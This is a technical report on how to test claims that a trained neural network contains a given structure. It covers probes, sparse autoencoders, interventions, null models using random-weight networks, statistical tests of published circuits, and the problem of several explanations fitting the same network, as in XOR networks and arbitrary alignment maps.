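# How to tell whether a trained neural network contains a proposed structure

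## What it means to say that a network contains a structure

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output through many layers of arithmetic. Its designers choose the layout of the layers and the training procedure. Training then sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the arithmetic does. Interpretability is the study of what training has produced. Its researchers often report finding something inside a network, such as a grammar tree, a map of a game board, or a set of beliefs. These are claims about latent structure, which is a set of internal states and relations among them that the outputs do not directly show.

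The claim that a network contains a structure can mean very different things. "The network has a map of the board" might mean that we can calculate in advance how changing certain internal numbers would change the network's moves. It might also mean that a plot looked like a board.

### Activations, and three ways of studying them

When a network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. In the base version of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, each layer computes 768 activations for every word or word fragment, so the activations for a word form a point in a 768-dimensional space.

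A probe is a small model trained to read a chosen property from activations, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a film review is favourable. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the property as present if the total passes a threshold. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a boom in probing between 2016 and 2019 that produced a long catalogue of information present in activations. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, and the network may not use it.

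A probe needs a property named in advance, but a sparse autoencoder learns features first and researchers name them afterward. The autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds an activation from a dictionary of learned features. The dictionary has more features than the activation has dimensions, but only a few may be active at once. Researchers name a feature by looking at which texts activate it.

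An intervention is a deliberate change to an input or activation, followed by a measurement of the effect. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero. Patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another. For example, a researcher might ask a model for the capital of France and then for the capital of Italy, copy one layer's activation from the first run into the second, and measure how far the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. A component is necessary for a behaviour if ablating it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when activations from a different run replace everything else. Small sets of components that are both necessary and sufficient are rare. According to Barez and colleagues, a proposed circuit (a sub-network proposed to produce a behaviour) typically explains 60–80% of the variance in that behaviour.

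### A description and a model of the same pattern

Suppose a researcher collects a language model's activations for number words such as "two", "eight" and "twenty", and finds a direction in the 768-dimensional space along which the words fall in numerical order. She writes that the model has a number line. This is a post hoc description, meaning that it was fitted to results she had already seen and doesn't rule out any results she hasn't seen. She could have written the same sentence if the larger numbers had been bunched together or spread apart.

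A formal relational model is a mathematical statement of how the parts of the structure relate, precise enough that measurements could show it to be false. For example, one model might place the word for the number *n* at position *a* + *b* log *n*, so that every doubling covers the same distance. Another might place it at *a* + *bn*, so that every increase of one covers the same distance. If "two" is at position 1 and "eight" is at position 3, the logarithmic model puts "thirty-two" at 5, while the evenly spaced model puts it at 11. Measuring the position of "thirty-two" will therefore rule out at least one of the models.

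She needs to be careful about which words she looks at, though, because she chose the direction after seeing the activations, and 768 dimensions leave a great deal to choose from. The point is easiest to see with a probe. Suppose that 300 sentences give 300 activations, and that someone labels each sentence +1 or −1. To reproduce the labels exactly, a linear probe needs a list of weights *w* such that

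*x*ᵢ · *w* = *y*ᵢ for every *i* from 1 to 300,

where *x*ᵢ is the activation for sentence *i* and *y*ᵢ is its label. That makes 300 equations in 768 unknowns. If the points are in general position, which here means that no activation is a weighted sum of the others, a solution exists whatever the labels are. There are 2³⁰⁰ ways to label the sentences, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and the probe can fit every one of them perfectly, including the ones that come from tossing a coin. So a perfect fit on those 300 points is no evidence of structure at all.

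The number line has the same weakness. If twenty number words are in general position, we can find one direction along which they are spaced exactly logarithmically and another along which they are spaced exactly evenly. We can distinguish the two models only by testing them on words that weren't used to choose the directions.

Arbitrary labels are harder for a probe to fit when there are more data points. With 1,536 points in general position, twice the number of dimensions, a linear probe without a threshold can fit half of all possible labellings. With 2,000 points, it can fit fewer than one in a trillion trillion. Real activations often lie near a lower-dimensional surface, which changes these counts. The usual remedy is to score the probe on points it was not trained on, where its accuracy on coin-toss labels will be about 50%.

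### Where the demand for more came from

Interpretability researchers have been criticized for settling for descriptions since at least 2020, when Leavitt and Morcos published *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. They thought the field relied too much on striking visualizations and suggestive neurons, and too little on hypotheses that could be proven wrong. They cited other researchers' earlier findings that many studies of saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an input that most affected a network's output, had no clear baseline for comparison. They also discussed a neuron that tracked sentiment in a network trained to predict text. When other researchers ablated it, the network's ability to detect sentiment hardly changed. The description of the neuron may well have been accurate, but the assumption that the network depended on it was unsupported. Leavitt and Morcos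 acknowledge that ablating single neurons is a limited test, since other neurons can carry the same information.

Leavitt and Morcos rewrite one hypothesis in steps until it is strong. It begins as "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function", where a DNN is a deep neural network and a feature-selective neuron is one that responds mainly to one kind of thing, such as curves. Nothing could refute this, because "foundation" has no fixed meaning. The second version is that if selectivity matters, selective neurons should exist. That could be false, but some such neurons would turn up by chance, and they could exist without mattering. The third version predicts that ablating them will lower the network's accuracy. The final version, which is close to a formal model, predicts that ablating curve-selective neurons will lower accuracy on round objects *in proportion to* how selective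 the neurons are. Leavitt and Morcos compare this with a rival hypothesis that the network relies on combinations of many neurons, in which case zeroing the combination should do more damage than ablating single neurons.

Naomi Saphra made a different complaint in *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient in 2023. She criticized just-so stories, which are pleasing causal accounts of a pattern in a finished network that ignore how the pattern arose. Patterns can be vestiges of an earlier stage of training, or side effects of training. For example, in some language models, words close together in a sentence's grammar tree also have similar activations. The similarity could arise because the model represents grammar, or simply because words close in the tree tend to occur together often ("football match"). Saphra is more confident in the grammatical explanation for some models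 because they learn local patterns early in training, and learn longer dependencies more easily when these can build on short familiar phrases.

Saphra and her coauthors found that text classifiers trained from different random seeds fell into clusters that generalised differently. They suspected that training had trapped the models in separate regions, but one cluster might instead have held slower learners that would eventually join the other. Checkpoints saved during training could distinguish between these explanations. Models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, although some others crossed over. Saphra does not think that every claim needs evidence from training. A researcher can establish from the finished network that a neuron responds to some property or that a layer still holds some information. Causal claims need interventions, which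 the training record alone does not provide.

The most explicit recent demand is from Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. They want interpretability claims to be falsifiable (a targeted test could show them wrong), reproducible (the same mechanism turns up across runs and survives small disturbances) and predictive (they state what should happen under conditions nobody has yet tried). They rate four families of method:

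| Family of method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models are networks built to route their decisions through concepts that experts have labelled. "Attention" means explaining an output by the weights a language model gives to different words of its input. No family meets all three criteria. These ratings are a position paper's judgements, made without a scoring procedure, so the "maybes" are weak evidence. The "no" for sparse autoencoders is better supported. Lee and colleagues point to evidence that an autoencoder's findings depend on the data it was given. In one study, a feature for refusing requests, found with chat-formatted text, did not carry over to ordinary web text.

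### Five tests

Nobody has turned these demands into a common procedure. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues report in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) that the field has no widely accepted and consistently enforced way to check its experiments. Barez and colleagues agree that standardised evaluation is lacking and propose five dimensions as a starting point: attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. The five tests below differ from those dimensions and are this report's way of organising the literature, not an agreed standard.

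1. The model is formal.
2. It was fixed before the result was seen.
3. It predicts held-out results.
4. It beats a null model.
5. It is singled out among rivals.

A claim can pass some of these five tests and fail others. Even if it passes all of them, philosophers could still dispute whether the structure is in the network or only in a good model of it.

**The model is formal** if two people working from it separately would derive the same prediction. *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, gives counterfactual explanations as a good example because they are defined exactly, as the smallest feasible change to an input that would alter the output. It contrasts them with work that extracts "human-understandable concepts" without defining a concept. Formality also makes it harder to rescue a failed model. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025)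 borrow the physicist David Deutsch's idea that a good explanation is hard to vary. They score an explanation *E* as log *P*(data | *E*) − *k*(*E*), where *k* measures its complexity, and an explanation is hard to vary when no small edit improves the score. If "thirty-two" lands in the wrong place, the researcher can always add an exception for it, but the exception increases *k*(*E*), which is subtracted from the score.

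**It was fixed before the result was seen** is a test of the order of events. Psychologists began registering hypotheses in advance to meet this test, after many of their published findings failed to replicate. In interpretability, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measured how often two defensible ways of analysing the same network lead to different claims about it. The study registered beforehand that disagreement would count as a failure if it exceeded 20% of pairs and the lower end of the confidence interval was also above 20%. It found disagreement in 73% of pairs. Because the threshold was registered first, readers have no reason to suspect that it was chosen to suit the result. Without registration, they would have only the paper's own account of which came first.

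**It predicts held-out results** if it succeeds on data, inputs or networks that played no part in building it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish accuracy, how well an explanation fits the data available when it was devised, from fruitfulness, how well it does on data that arrived later. Whether data are held out depends on whether they influenced the model, not on when the test was run. A researcher who tries forty models on the same held-out sentences and reports the best one has used those sentences to choose it, so they no longer count as held out. Checking a model against the data that suggested it doesn't test a prediction either, even if the researcher wrote the model down first.

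A test is harder the further the new results lie from the old ones. Predicting results for more sentences of the same sort is easy. Predicting the result of an intervention is harder, because it requires predicting what the network will do in a state that nobody has observed. For example, the researcher could push the activation for "eight" two units along the line and ask the network questions about the number. If the logarithmic model is right, the network should answer as if it had read "thirty-two". If the evenly spaced model is right, it should answer as if it had read "fourteen". If the direction merely correlates with size and the network never uses it, the answers should not change. A failed prediction is less informative than a successful one because, as Saphra warns, an intervention can push a network into conditions it never met in training, where it may behave erratically for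 reasons unrelated to the hypothesis.

A result **beats a null model** if it is better than what the same method achieves on a case known to lack the structure. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), by Hewitt and Liang, supplied a standard version for probes, which assigns labels to words at random so that any success must come from the probe's own capacity to memorise. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes probes trained to track the running state of three small tasks (whether a count is odd or even, how brackets nest, how three objects have been permuted) and matching probes trained on labels shuffled across sequences. The shuffled-label probes stayed at the baselines of 50%, 24% and 18%, while almost all the real probes scored close to 100% and the weakest reached 94%. These results rule out memorisation by the probe, but the control leaves the network's trained weights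 in place, so it does not test whether a probe would also succeed on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a probe can predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from a BERT whose weights are random.

**It is singled out among rivals** if the evidence excludes the other explanations that would fit. Statisticians call the general property identifiability. Lee and colleagues illustrate its absence with a program that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and has to pick a gender for the doctor. Suppose one neuron controls the choice of the masculine *el*, and in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might respond to doctors, in which case the program is guessing gender from profession. Or it might respond to men, which would be unobjectionable. Both explanations fit every training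 example, and a probe for either would score perfectly. More data of the same kind would not distinguish them, but a sentence about a man who isn't a doctor, or about a doctor who is a woman, would.

The rival explanations are not always this easy to list. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, the two most common conclusions were that a behaviour came from the network's early layers (41% of the analyses) and that the same behaviour came from its late layers (28%). *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends that researchers state, along with any claim, which quantity they are estimating, which interventions they allow and which explanations they cannot tell apart with their evidence. For the Spanish neuron, the claim would have to be "doctor or man" until someone had tried the odd sentences.

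## Structure that interpretability methods find in random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. The standard analysis of the time tested many small regions of the brain for a link between each region's signal and the emotions in the photographs. It found statistically significant links in some regions of the salmon's brain because it did not correct for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 10,000 tests on noise will give about 500 false alarms. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 10,000 tests a region would need a *p*-value below 0.000005 instead of 0.05.

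*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "dead salmon" to name a kind of false positive, in which a researcher runs a complete analysis on a system known to lack the mechanism in question and still gets an explanation. A researcher can easily make such a system by keeping a neural network's architecture and replacing its weights with random numbers. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency methods this way and found that the maps could still look plausible. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks, which randomise the labels instead of the weights.

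### Sentiment in a random BERT

The paper's first example uses a BERT with random weights and 300 sentences, labelled positive or negative, from film reviews on IMDb. At every layer, the activations for the words in each sentence are averaged. One analysis takes the principal components of these averages, the directions along which they vary most, and correlates each with the sentiment labels. Several components correlate with the labels at *p* < 0.05. The analysis deliberately omits the correction for multiple comparisons, to imitate the salmon study, and according to the paper the correlations would probably not survive one. The second analysis is the sentiment probe described earlier, which beat chance on held-out sentences.

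The paper calls this example the easy case because a correction removes it. In the harder case, a probe beats chance by a wide margin, and correcting for the number of tests makes no difference. A BERT with random weights still gives each word its own vector. If a review contains "awful", the vector for "awful" is part of the average, and a probe can learn that it goes with bad reviews. The probe is using information that was already in the review and that the random layers did not destroy.

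### Testing against random copies

The proposed remedy is to change what the result has to beat. The researcher first runs the method on the trained network and records a score, such as a probe's accuracy. She then makes *B* copies of the network with random weights, runs the same method on each from the beginning, including training a new probe, and records those scores too. The *p*-value is

*p* = (1 + the number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (*B* + 1).

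If 3 of 100 copies match the trained network, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. We add 1 to both numbers to count the trained network as a member of the group. If training made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to have any rank in the group, so a *p*-value of 0.05 or less would occur at most 5% of the time. This is true for any number of copies *B*, but the smallest possible *p* is 1/(*B* + 1), which is 0.048 with 20 copies and 0.0099 with 100.

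*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random copies in each. The first is sentiment again, now with 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a large margin, but no layer is statistically distinguishable from the random copies, although the later layers show an upward trend. BERT may still represent sentiment, because a linear probe on averaged activations is crude and the test can miss a difference that exists. But a researcher who compared the probe only with guessing would have attributed to training a result that random weights also give.

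In the part-of-speech test with 500 sentences, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. The effects are much smaller when measured against the random copies than against a baseline that always guesses the most common tag.

The third task is to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160m, a small open language model. The random copies keep the trained embeddings, which are the vectors the model assigns to words and word fragments before the first layer, and only the layers above them are random. The embeddings alone account for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, roughly 100 standard deviations better than guessing. Random layers reduce this to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers improve on the embeddings only slightly, and by the final layers they are about 25 standard deviations ahead of the random ones. Much of the geographic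 information is therefore already in the embeddings. Because the embeddings are also a product of training, the model did learn geography, but these results don't justify saying that its layers compute where places are.

### When a positive result on a random network is true

The salmon is an imperfect analogy because the fish had no information about the photographs, whereas a random network receives the whole review. A positive result on the random network is true if the claim is that its activations carry information about sentiment, but false if the claim is that training taught it to compute sentiment. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this point for parts of speech, and treats the trained network's advantage over the random copies as the quantity of interest. It also suggests contrasting these tasks with a property that a linear probe cannot read from the words alone.

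Random weights are only one of the null models the paper offers. The others destroy less of the network, so they answer narrower questions.

| Null model | What it keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The layout of the network | Does the result depend on training at all? |
| Layers random, embeddings trained | The vector for each word | Was the information already in the embeddings? |
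| One block of layers reinitialised | Every other block | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
| Random rotation of a layer's activations | Distances and angles between activations | Does the result depend on particular neurons? |
| Checkpoint from partway through training | Whatever the network had learned by then | Does the result need the full course of training? |
| Shuffled labels | The whole trained network | Would the method fit labels that mean nothing? |

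A researcher has to match the null to the claim. Rotating the activations is a poor null for a linear probe, because applying the same rotation to the probe's weights gives the same score. It is a good null for a claim about single neurons, because the rotation mixes them together. None of these nulls requires retraining the network, and several need at most one run of it, so saving compute is a weak reason to leave them out.

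### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Because sparse autoencoders find their own features, one might expect them to find little in a random network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each:

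- the trained model;
- a model with all its weights redrawn at random, at the same scale as the trained weights;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept;
- the model as it stood before its first step of training;
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each word's embedding.

They trained autoencoders on 100 million tokens (words or word fragments) of text, with dictionaries 64 times larger than the activations and 32 features active at a time. For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 features and used a language model to describe each one from texts that activated it. They then gave the language model new texts with some words marked, and had it predict from the description whether the marked words were the ones that activated the feature. The score is the probability of ranking a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5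 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the curves for the trained version and the three random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. For scale, sixteen features from the trained model scored between 0.63 and 0.99, and four early-layer features from the control scored between 0.46 and 0.57. The random versions scored relatively low in the smallest model, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. This fits a 2023 result from Bricken and colleagues, who found that such scores did separate trained from random one-layer transformers. Researchers working with chess networks also found that autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

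The features differed even where the scores did not. In the untrained model, one feature responded to the word "papers", whether the text was about abrasive papers, students' papers or a driver's papers. Another responded to "trainers", meaning people, shoes or simulators. Features like these are easy to describe and easily score well. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained model but stayed low in the random models. Only the trained model had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. So the autoencoders picked up something that training had produced and that the standard score did not reflect. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing more from trained models than from random ones.

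Heap and colleagues also offer two possible explanations for why random networks score so well. The first is that text already has sparse structure and random layers preserve it. Suppose an input *x* equals *Dz*, where *z* is a long list of feature values, nearly all of them zero, and *D* is a matrix that packs them into fewer dimensions. A random layer without a nonlinearity multiplies *x* by a matrix *W*, which gives *WDz*, so the same sparse *z* is still there, packed by *WD* instead of *D*. The second explanation is that random layers create sparse structure. When they passed Gaussian noise through a small random network, the output was easier to rebuild from a few features than the noise was.

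The reply that random networks preserve something real depends on which account is right. If the first is right, the autoencoder's features describe real structure in the text, even though training the network had no part in them. If the second is right, some of the features describe neither the text nor anything learned. Heap and colleagues found some support for both accounts and left open which matters more in transformers.

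The choice of null model also affected the result. Models with redrawn weights resembled the trained model more closely than the untrained model did, probably because redrawing preserved the scale of the trained weights. Using only the untrained model for comparison would have shown a larger gap, part of it due to scale.

The closest thing to a replication is in an appendix to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), which compares a trained GPT-2 with a random one. Descriptions of the random model's features could again score highly, but the features did not recur when the autoencoder was retrained from a different random seed. Agreement across seeds may therefore distinguish trained models from random ones when description scores do not.

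Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used trained language models but randomised parts of the autoencoders. The encoder determines which features are active, and the decoder holds the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction. One baseline fixed the decoder at random directions, and a second fixed the encoder at random values. A third trained the decoder's directions but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting points at 0.8 or above. The baselines scored close to fully trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on finding single features that match a concept (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing one fact without disturbing others (0.73 against 0.72).

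These figures overstate how well random directions do. The close match on editing comes from the third baseline, which is not very random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that point (0.8² + 0.6² = 1), which leaves plenty of room to learn. The two stricter baselines scored only about 0.57 to 0.63 on editing, and with the encoder fixed, only about 30% of features reached an interpretability score above 0.7. The result for matching concepts is more damaging, because with the decoder fixed at random, the best single feature predicted a concept as well as a trained autoencoder's best feature (both scored 0.70). When a researcher can choose from more than 70,000 features, some will line up with a concept by luck, as in the salmon example.

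Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so that they could check which ones autoencoders recovered. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth, the design that Heap and colleagues used, recovered 43%. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

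### Explanations as surrogate models

Missing corrections, information inherited from the input and scores that reward easy features are different faults, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a common framework for telling them apart. It treats an explanation as a surrogate, a simpler model that answers questions about the network in the network's place. The researcher has to choose a distribution *μ* of queries, a set *E* of admissible explanations and a measure *D* of error. A query might be "what would the output be if this activation were zero?" The risk of an explanation *e* is its average error,

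*L*(*e*) = the average, over queries *q* drawn from *μ*, of *D*(the network's answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q*),

and the best explanation is the member of *E* with the lowest risk. For a linear probe, the queries ask which label goes with an activation, the admissible explanations are linear classifiers and the error is the classification loss. For a circuit, the queries ask what the network outputs when everything outside the circuit is ablated, and the admissible explanations are sub-networks.

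An explanation can then fail in four ways. Estimation error includes results that change with the random seed or the sample, and missing corrections for multiple tests. Ordinary statistical methods deal with it. Misspecification means that even the best explanation in *E* answers the queries badly, which a researcher can see from the lowest risk she achieves. Non-identifiability means that incompatible explanations do equally well. The fourth failure is a mismatch between estimand and claim, as when a researcher measures that a probe can read a concept but reports that the network computes it. The random BERT combines estimation error with this mismatch.

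Null models help mostly with the fourth. They do little about non-identifiability, which the paper regards as the deepest problem, because a trained network can outperform every random copy and still have several incompatible explanations. The framework also doesn't prevent researchers from choosing *μ*, *E* and *D* to favour a particular explanation. It calls for them to report the choice, so that readers can see that a short list of candidates is an assumption.

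### Statistical tests of published circuits

For circuits, the nearest existing practice is in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024). Several of its tests compare a circuit with random circuits drawn from the same trained network. The weights stay the same, so the null hypothesis is about which connections the researcher picked.

The tests covered six circuits. Two were synthetic circuits from small transformers whose weights encode a known program, so the correct circuit was known in advance. Researchers had found the other four by hand. The induction circuit continues a repeated pattern. For example, after "Vernon Dursley", it completes "Petunia Durs" with "ley". The indirect-object circuit supplies "Mary" after "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to". The greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the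 year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

Three of the five tests are strict:

- Equivalence asks whether the circuit alone outscores the full model on about half of the inputs, give or take 10 percentage points.
- Independence asks whether, once the circuit is gone, the rest of the network's score on an input is unrelated to the full model's score.
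- Minimality asks whether every connection matters. The test adds random, presumably useless paths to the circuit and measures how much removing one of their connections changes the score. Any original connection that matters no more than these is unnecessary.

The other two tests are more flexible. A circuit passes the sufficiency test if it reproduces the model's behaviour better than at least 90% of random circuits of a chosen size. It passes the partial necessity test if removing it does more damage than removing at least 90% of random circuits, drawn either from the rest of the network or from the whole network.

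| Test | Two synthetic circuits | Induction | Indirect object | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Partial necessity, against the rest of the network | – | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Partial necessity, against the whole network | – | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

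On sufficiency, the indirect-object and greater-than circuits beat random circuits 90% of the size of the full model, and the induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits 30% of its size. All four are therefore far from arbitrary selections of connections, though none is equivalent to the model it came from. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit, with little loss.

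Some of these passes are weaker evidence than others. A circuit passes the equivalence or independence test when the data do not show a problem, so a small sample makes passing easier, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss a real problem. Passes on partial necessity are weak evidence for the indirect-object and greater-than circuits, because part of the apparent damage came from the method of removal. Knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out either circuit alone when the replacement activations came from a similar sentence with the key words changed, but not when the replacements were zeros. All five tests evaluate one proposed circuit at a time, so a pass does not rule out that a different circuit would also pass.

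## Several explanations that fit the same network

To find out how many other circuits would pass, a researcher has to try them all, which is feasible only in a very small network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks with a handful of neurons on logic functions, which take two inputs of 0 or 1 and return 0 or 1. They then searched the networks for every explanation that met the field's usual criteria. In nearly every network, many explanations met them, so the criteria were not enough to identify a single one.

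### Two formulas for XOR

Their main example is XOR, or "exclusive or", which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1:

(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B).

Call this the not-both formula. Another way is to check separately for the two cases in which the answer is 1:

(A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A).

Call this the two-case formula. The table gives every intermediate value.

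| A | B | A OR B | NOT (A AND B) | A AND NOT B | B AND NOT A | Output of either formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formulas agree on all four possible inputs, so no test of outputs can separate them, but changing an intermediate value can. If we run the not-both formula on (1, 1) but replace the value of NOT (A AND B) with its value on (0, 0), which is 1, the output changes from 0 to 1 because A OR B is still 1. In the two-case formula, both intermediate values are 0 on both (1, 1) and (0, 0), so copying either or both leaves the output at 0.

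### Interchange interventions

The swap we just made is an interchange intervention, and researchers use it to test for causal abstraction, the claim that an algorithm and a network respond alike when matching parts of each are changed. The test has five steps:

1. Choose an algorithm, one of its intermediate values, and the part of the network that is supposed to hold that value.
2. Choose two inputs, called the base and the source.
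3. Run the algorithm on the source and note the intermediate value. Run it on the base with that value put in place of its own, and record the output.
4. Do the same in the network, copying the activation of the chosen part from the source run into the base run.
5. Check whether the two outputs agree.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs on which the network and the algorithm give the same output after the swap. XOR has 16 such pairs, so a researcher can test them all, but for larger tasks she tests a sample. A high score can be weak evidence that the network contains the algorithm. For the value NOT (A AND B), the swap changes the algorithm's output on only 5 of the 16 pairs, so a neuron with no effect on the network's output would still score 11 out of 16, or 69%.

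Even a perfect score for one formula does not exclude the other. We can build a network by hand in which both score 100%. Its first layer has three neurons, which set negative results to zero:

- *h*₁ = max(0, A − B), which equals A AND NOT B
- *h*₂ = max(0, B − A), which equals B AND NOT A
- *h*₃ = max(0, A + B − 1), which equals A AND B

Its second layer has two:

- *g*₁ = *h*₁ + *h*₂ + *h*₃, which equals A OR B
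- *g*₂ = 1 − *h*₃, which equals NOT (A AND B)

The output is *g*₁ + *g*₂ − 1, and we count anything above ½ as a 1. Swapping *g*₁ or *g*₂ between inputs changes the output as the not-both formula requires, because the sum exceeds ½ only when both are 1. Swapping *h*₁ or *h*₂ changes the output as the two-case formula requires, because the *h*₃ terms cancel, leaving *h*₁ + *h*₂. The intervention that separated the formulas on paper gives a 1 at *g*₂ and a 0 at *h*₁ and *h*₂. This intervention can therefore refute a formula at a particular place in a network, but not a formula for the network as a whole.

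The five neurons together can be well described as computing one set of values and then the other. Under that description, the two formulas are compatible. But the interchange test does not require an explanation of all five neurons, so a researcher who had looked only at the first layer would have reported the two-case formula with a perfect score.

### Counting the explanations

Méloux and colleagues distinguish two ways to search for an explanation. Researchers can first find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then interpret its neurons, or they can first choose an algorithm and then look for where the network carries it out.

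The circuit-first search ran every possible sub-network as if it were a complete network and kept those that made no errors. It then went through each of these circuits layer by layer and listed every logic gate consistent with each neuron's activations. The algorithm-first search tried assigning each intermediate value of a formula to every possible group of neurons and kept the assignments, or mappings, with perfect interchange accuracy.

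In one XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, 85 circuits reproduced the function perfectly. They had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, about 45,500 in total. The algorithm-first search tested only the not-both and two-case formulas and found perfect mappings for both, 159 in total.

These totals overstate how much the explanations disagree. An appendix lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit from another XOR network, and they fall into six groups of four. Within a group, the interpretations differ only in what a neuron would do with a combination of values that no input produces. A researcher could eliminate some of the 24 by intervening to create those combinations. In the same network, the algorithm-first search tested all 56 XOR formulas that the network was deep enough to compute, and four passed. All four are versions of the not-both formula, with 0 and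 1 relabelled or with a redundant check. The algorithm was therefore close to unique in that network, but its location was ambiguous because either of two neurons could hold A OR B.

The first network is harder to dismiss because two different formulas passed the interventional test there. Multiple explanations were also common. Among networks with at least one valid explanation, fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700.

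This may not carry over to large networks. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, and language models learn many tasks at once. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large networks should have to show why.

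### When every algorithm fits

In the XOR searches, each intermediate value had to occupy its own group of neurons. Larger networks often spread a value across many neurons, so researchers first transform the activations into new coordinates and swap those instead. They apply the transformation φ, called an alignment map, to the base and source activations, copy the chosen coordinates from source to base, apply the inverse of φ, and run the rest of the network. The standard method, distributed alignment search, learns the φ that best matches the algorithm from among rotations and similar linear maps, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be linear.

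Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved what happens without that restriction. Given any network and any algorithm for the same task, there is an alignment map under which they match perfectly on every interchange intervention. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as sentences and digital images can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
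- At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give every intermediate value its own coordinate in the right order, with one to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Most of these are mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that, with exact arithmetic, the second almost surely holds for untrained transformers, the usual design for language models. The third can fail in models with very large vocabularies, although it seems to hold in practice.

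The proof constructs φ as a kind of look-up table. Real inputs produce only a tiny fraction of the possible activations. A swap creates a combination of coordinates that no input produces, and the inverse of φ can send that combination to any unused point. The proof uses a point that the rest of the network turns into the output the algorithm requires. For example, when we copy a value from (0, 0) into (1, 1), the not-both formula requires a 1 and the two-case formula requires a 0. A researcher can use a map that sends the combination to a point where the network outputs 1 or to one where it outputs 0, depending on which formula they favour, so both formulas can get a perfect score on the same network.

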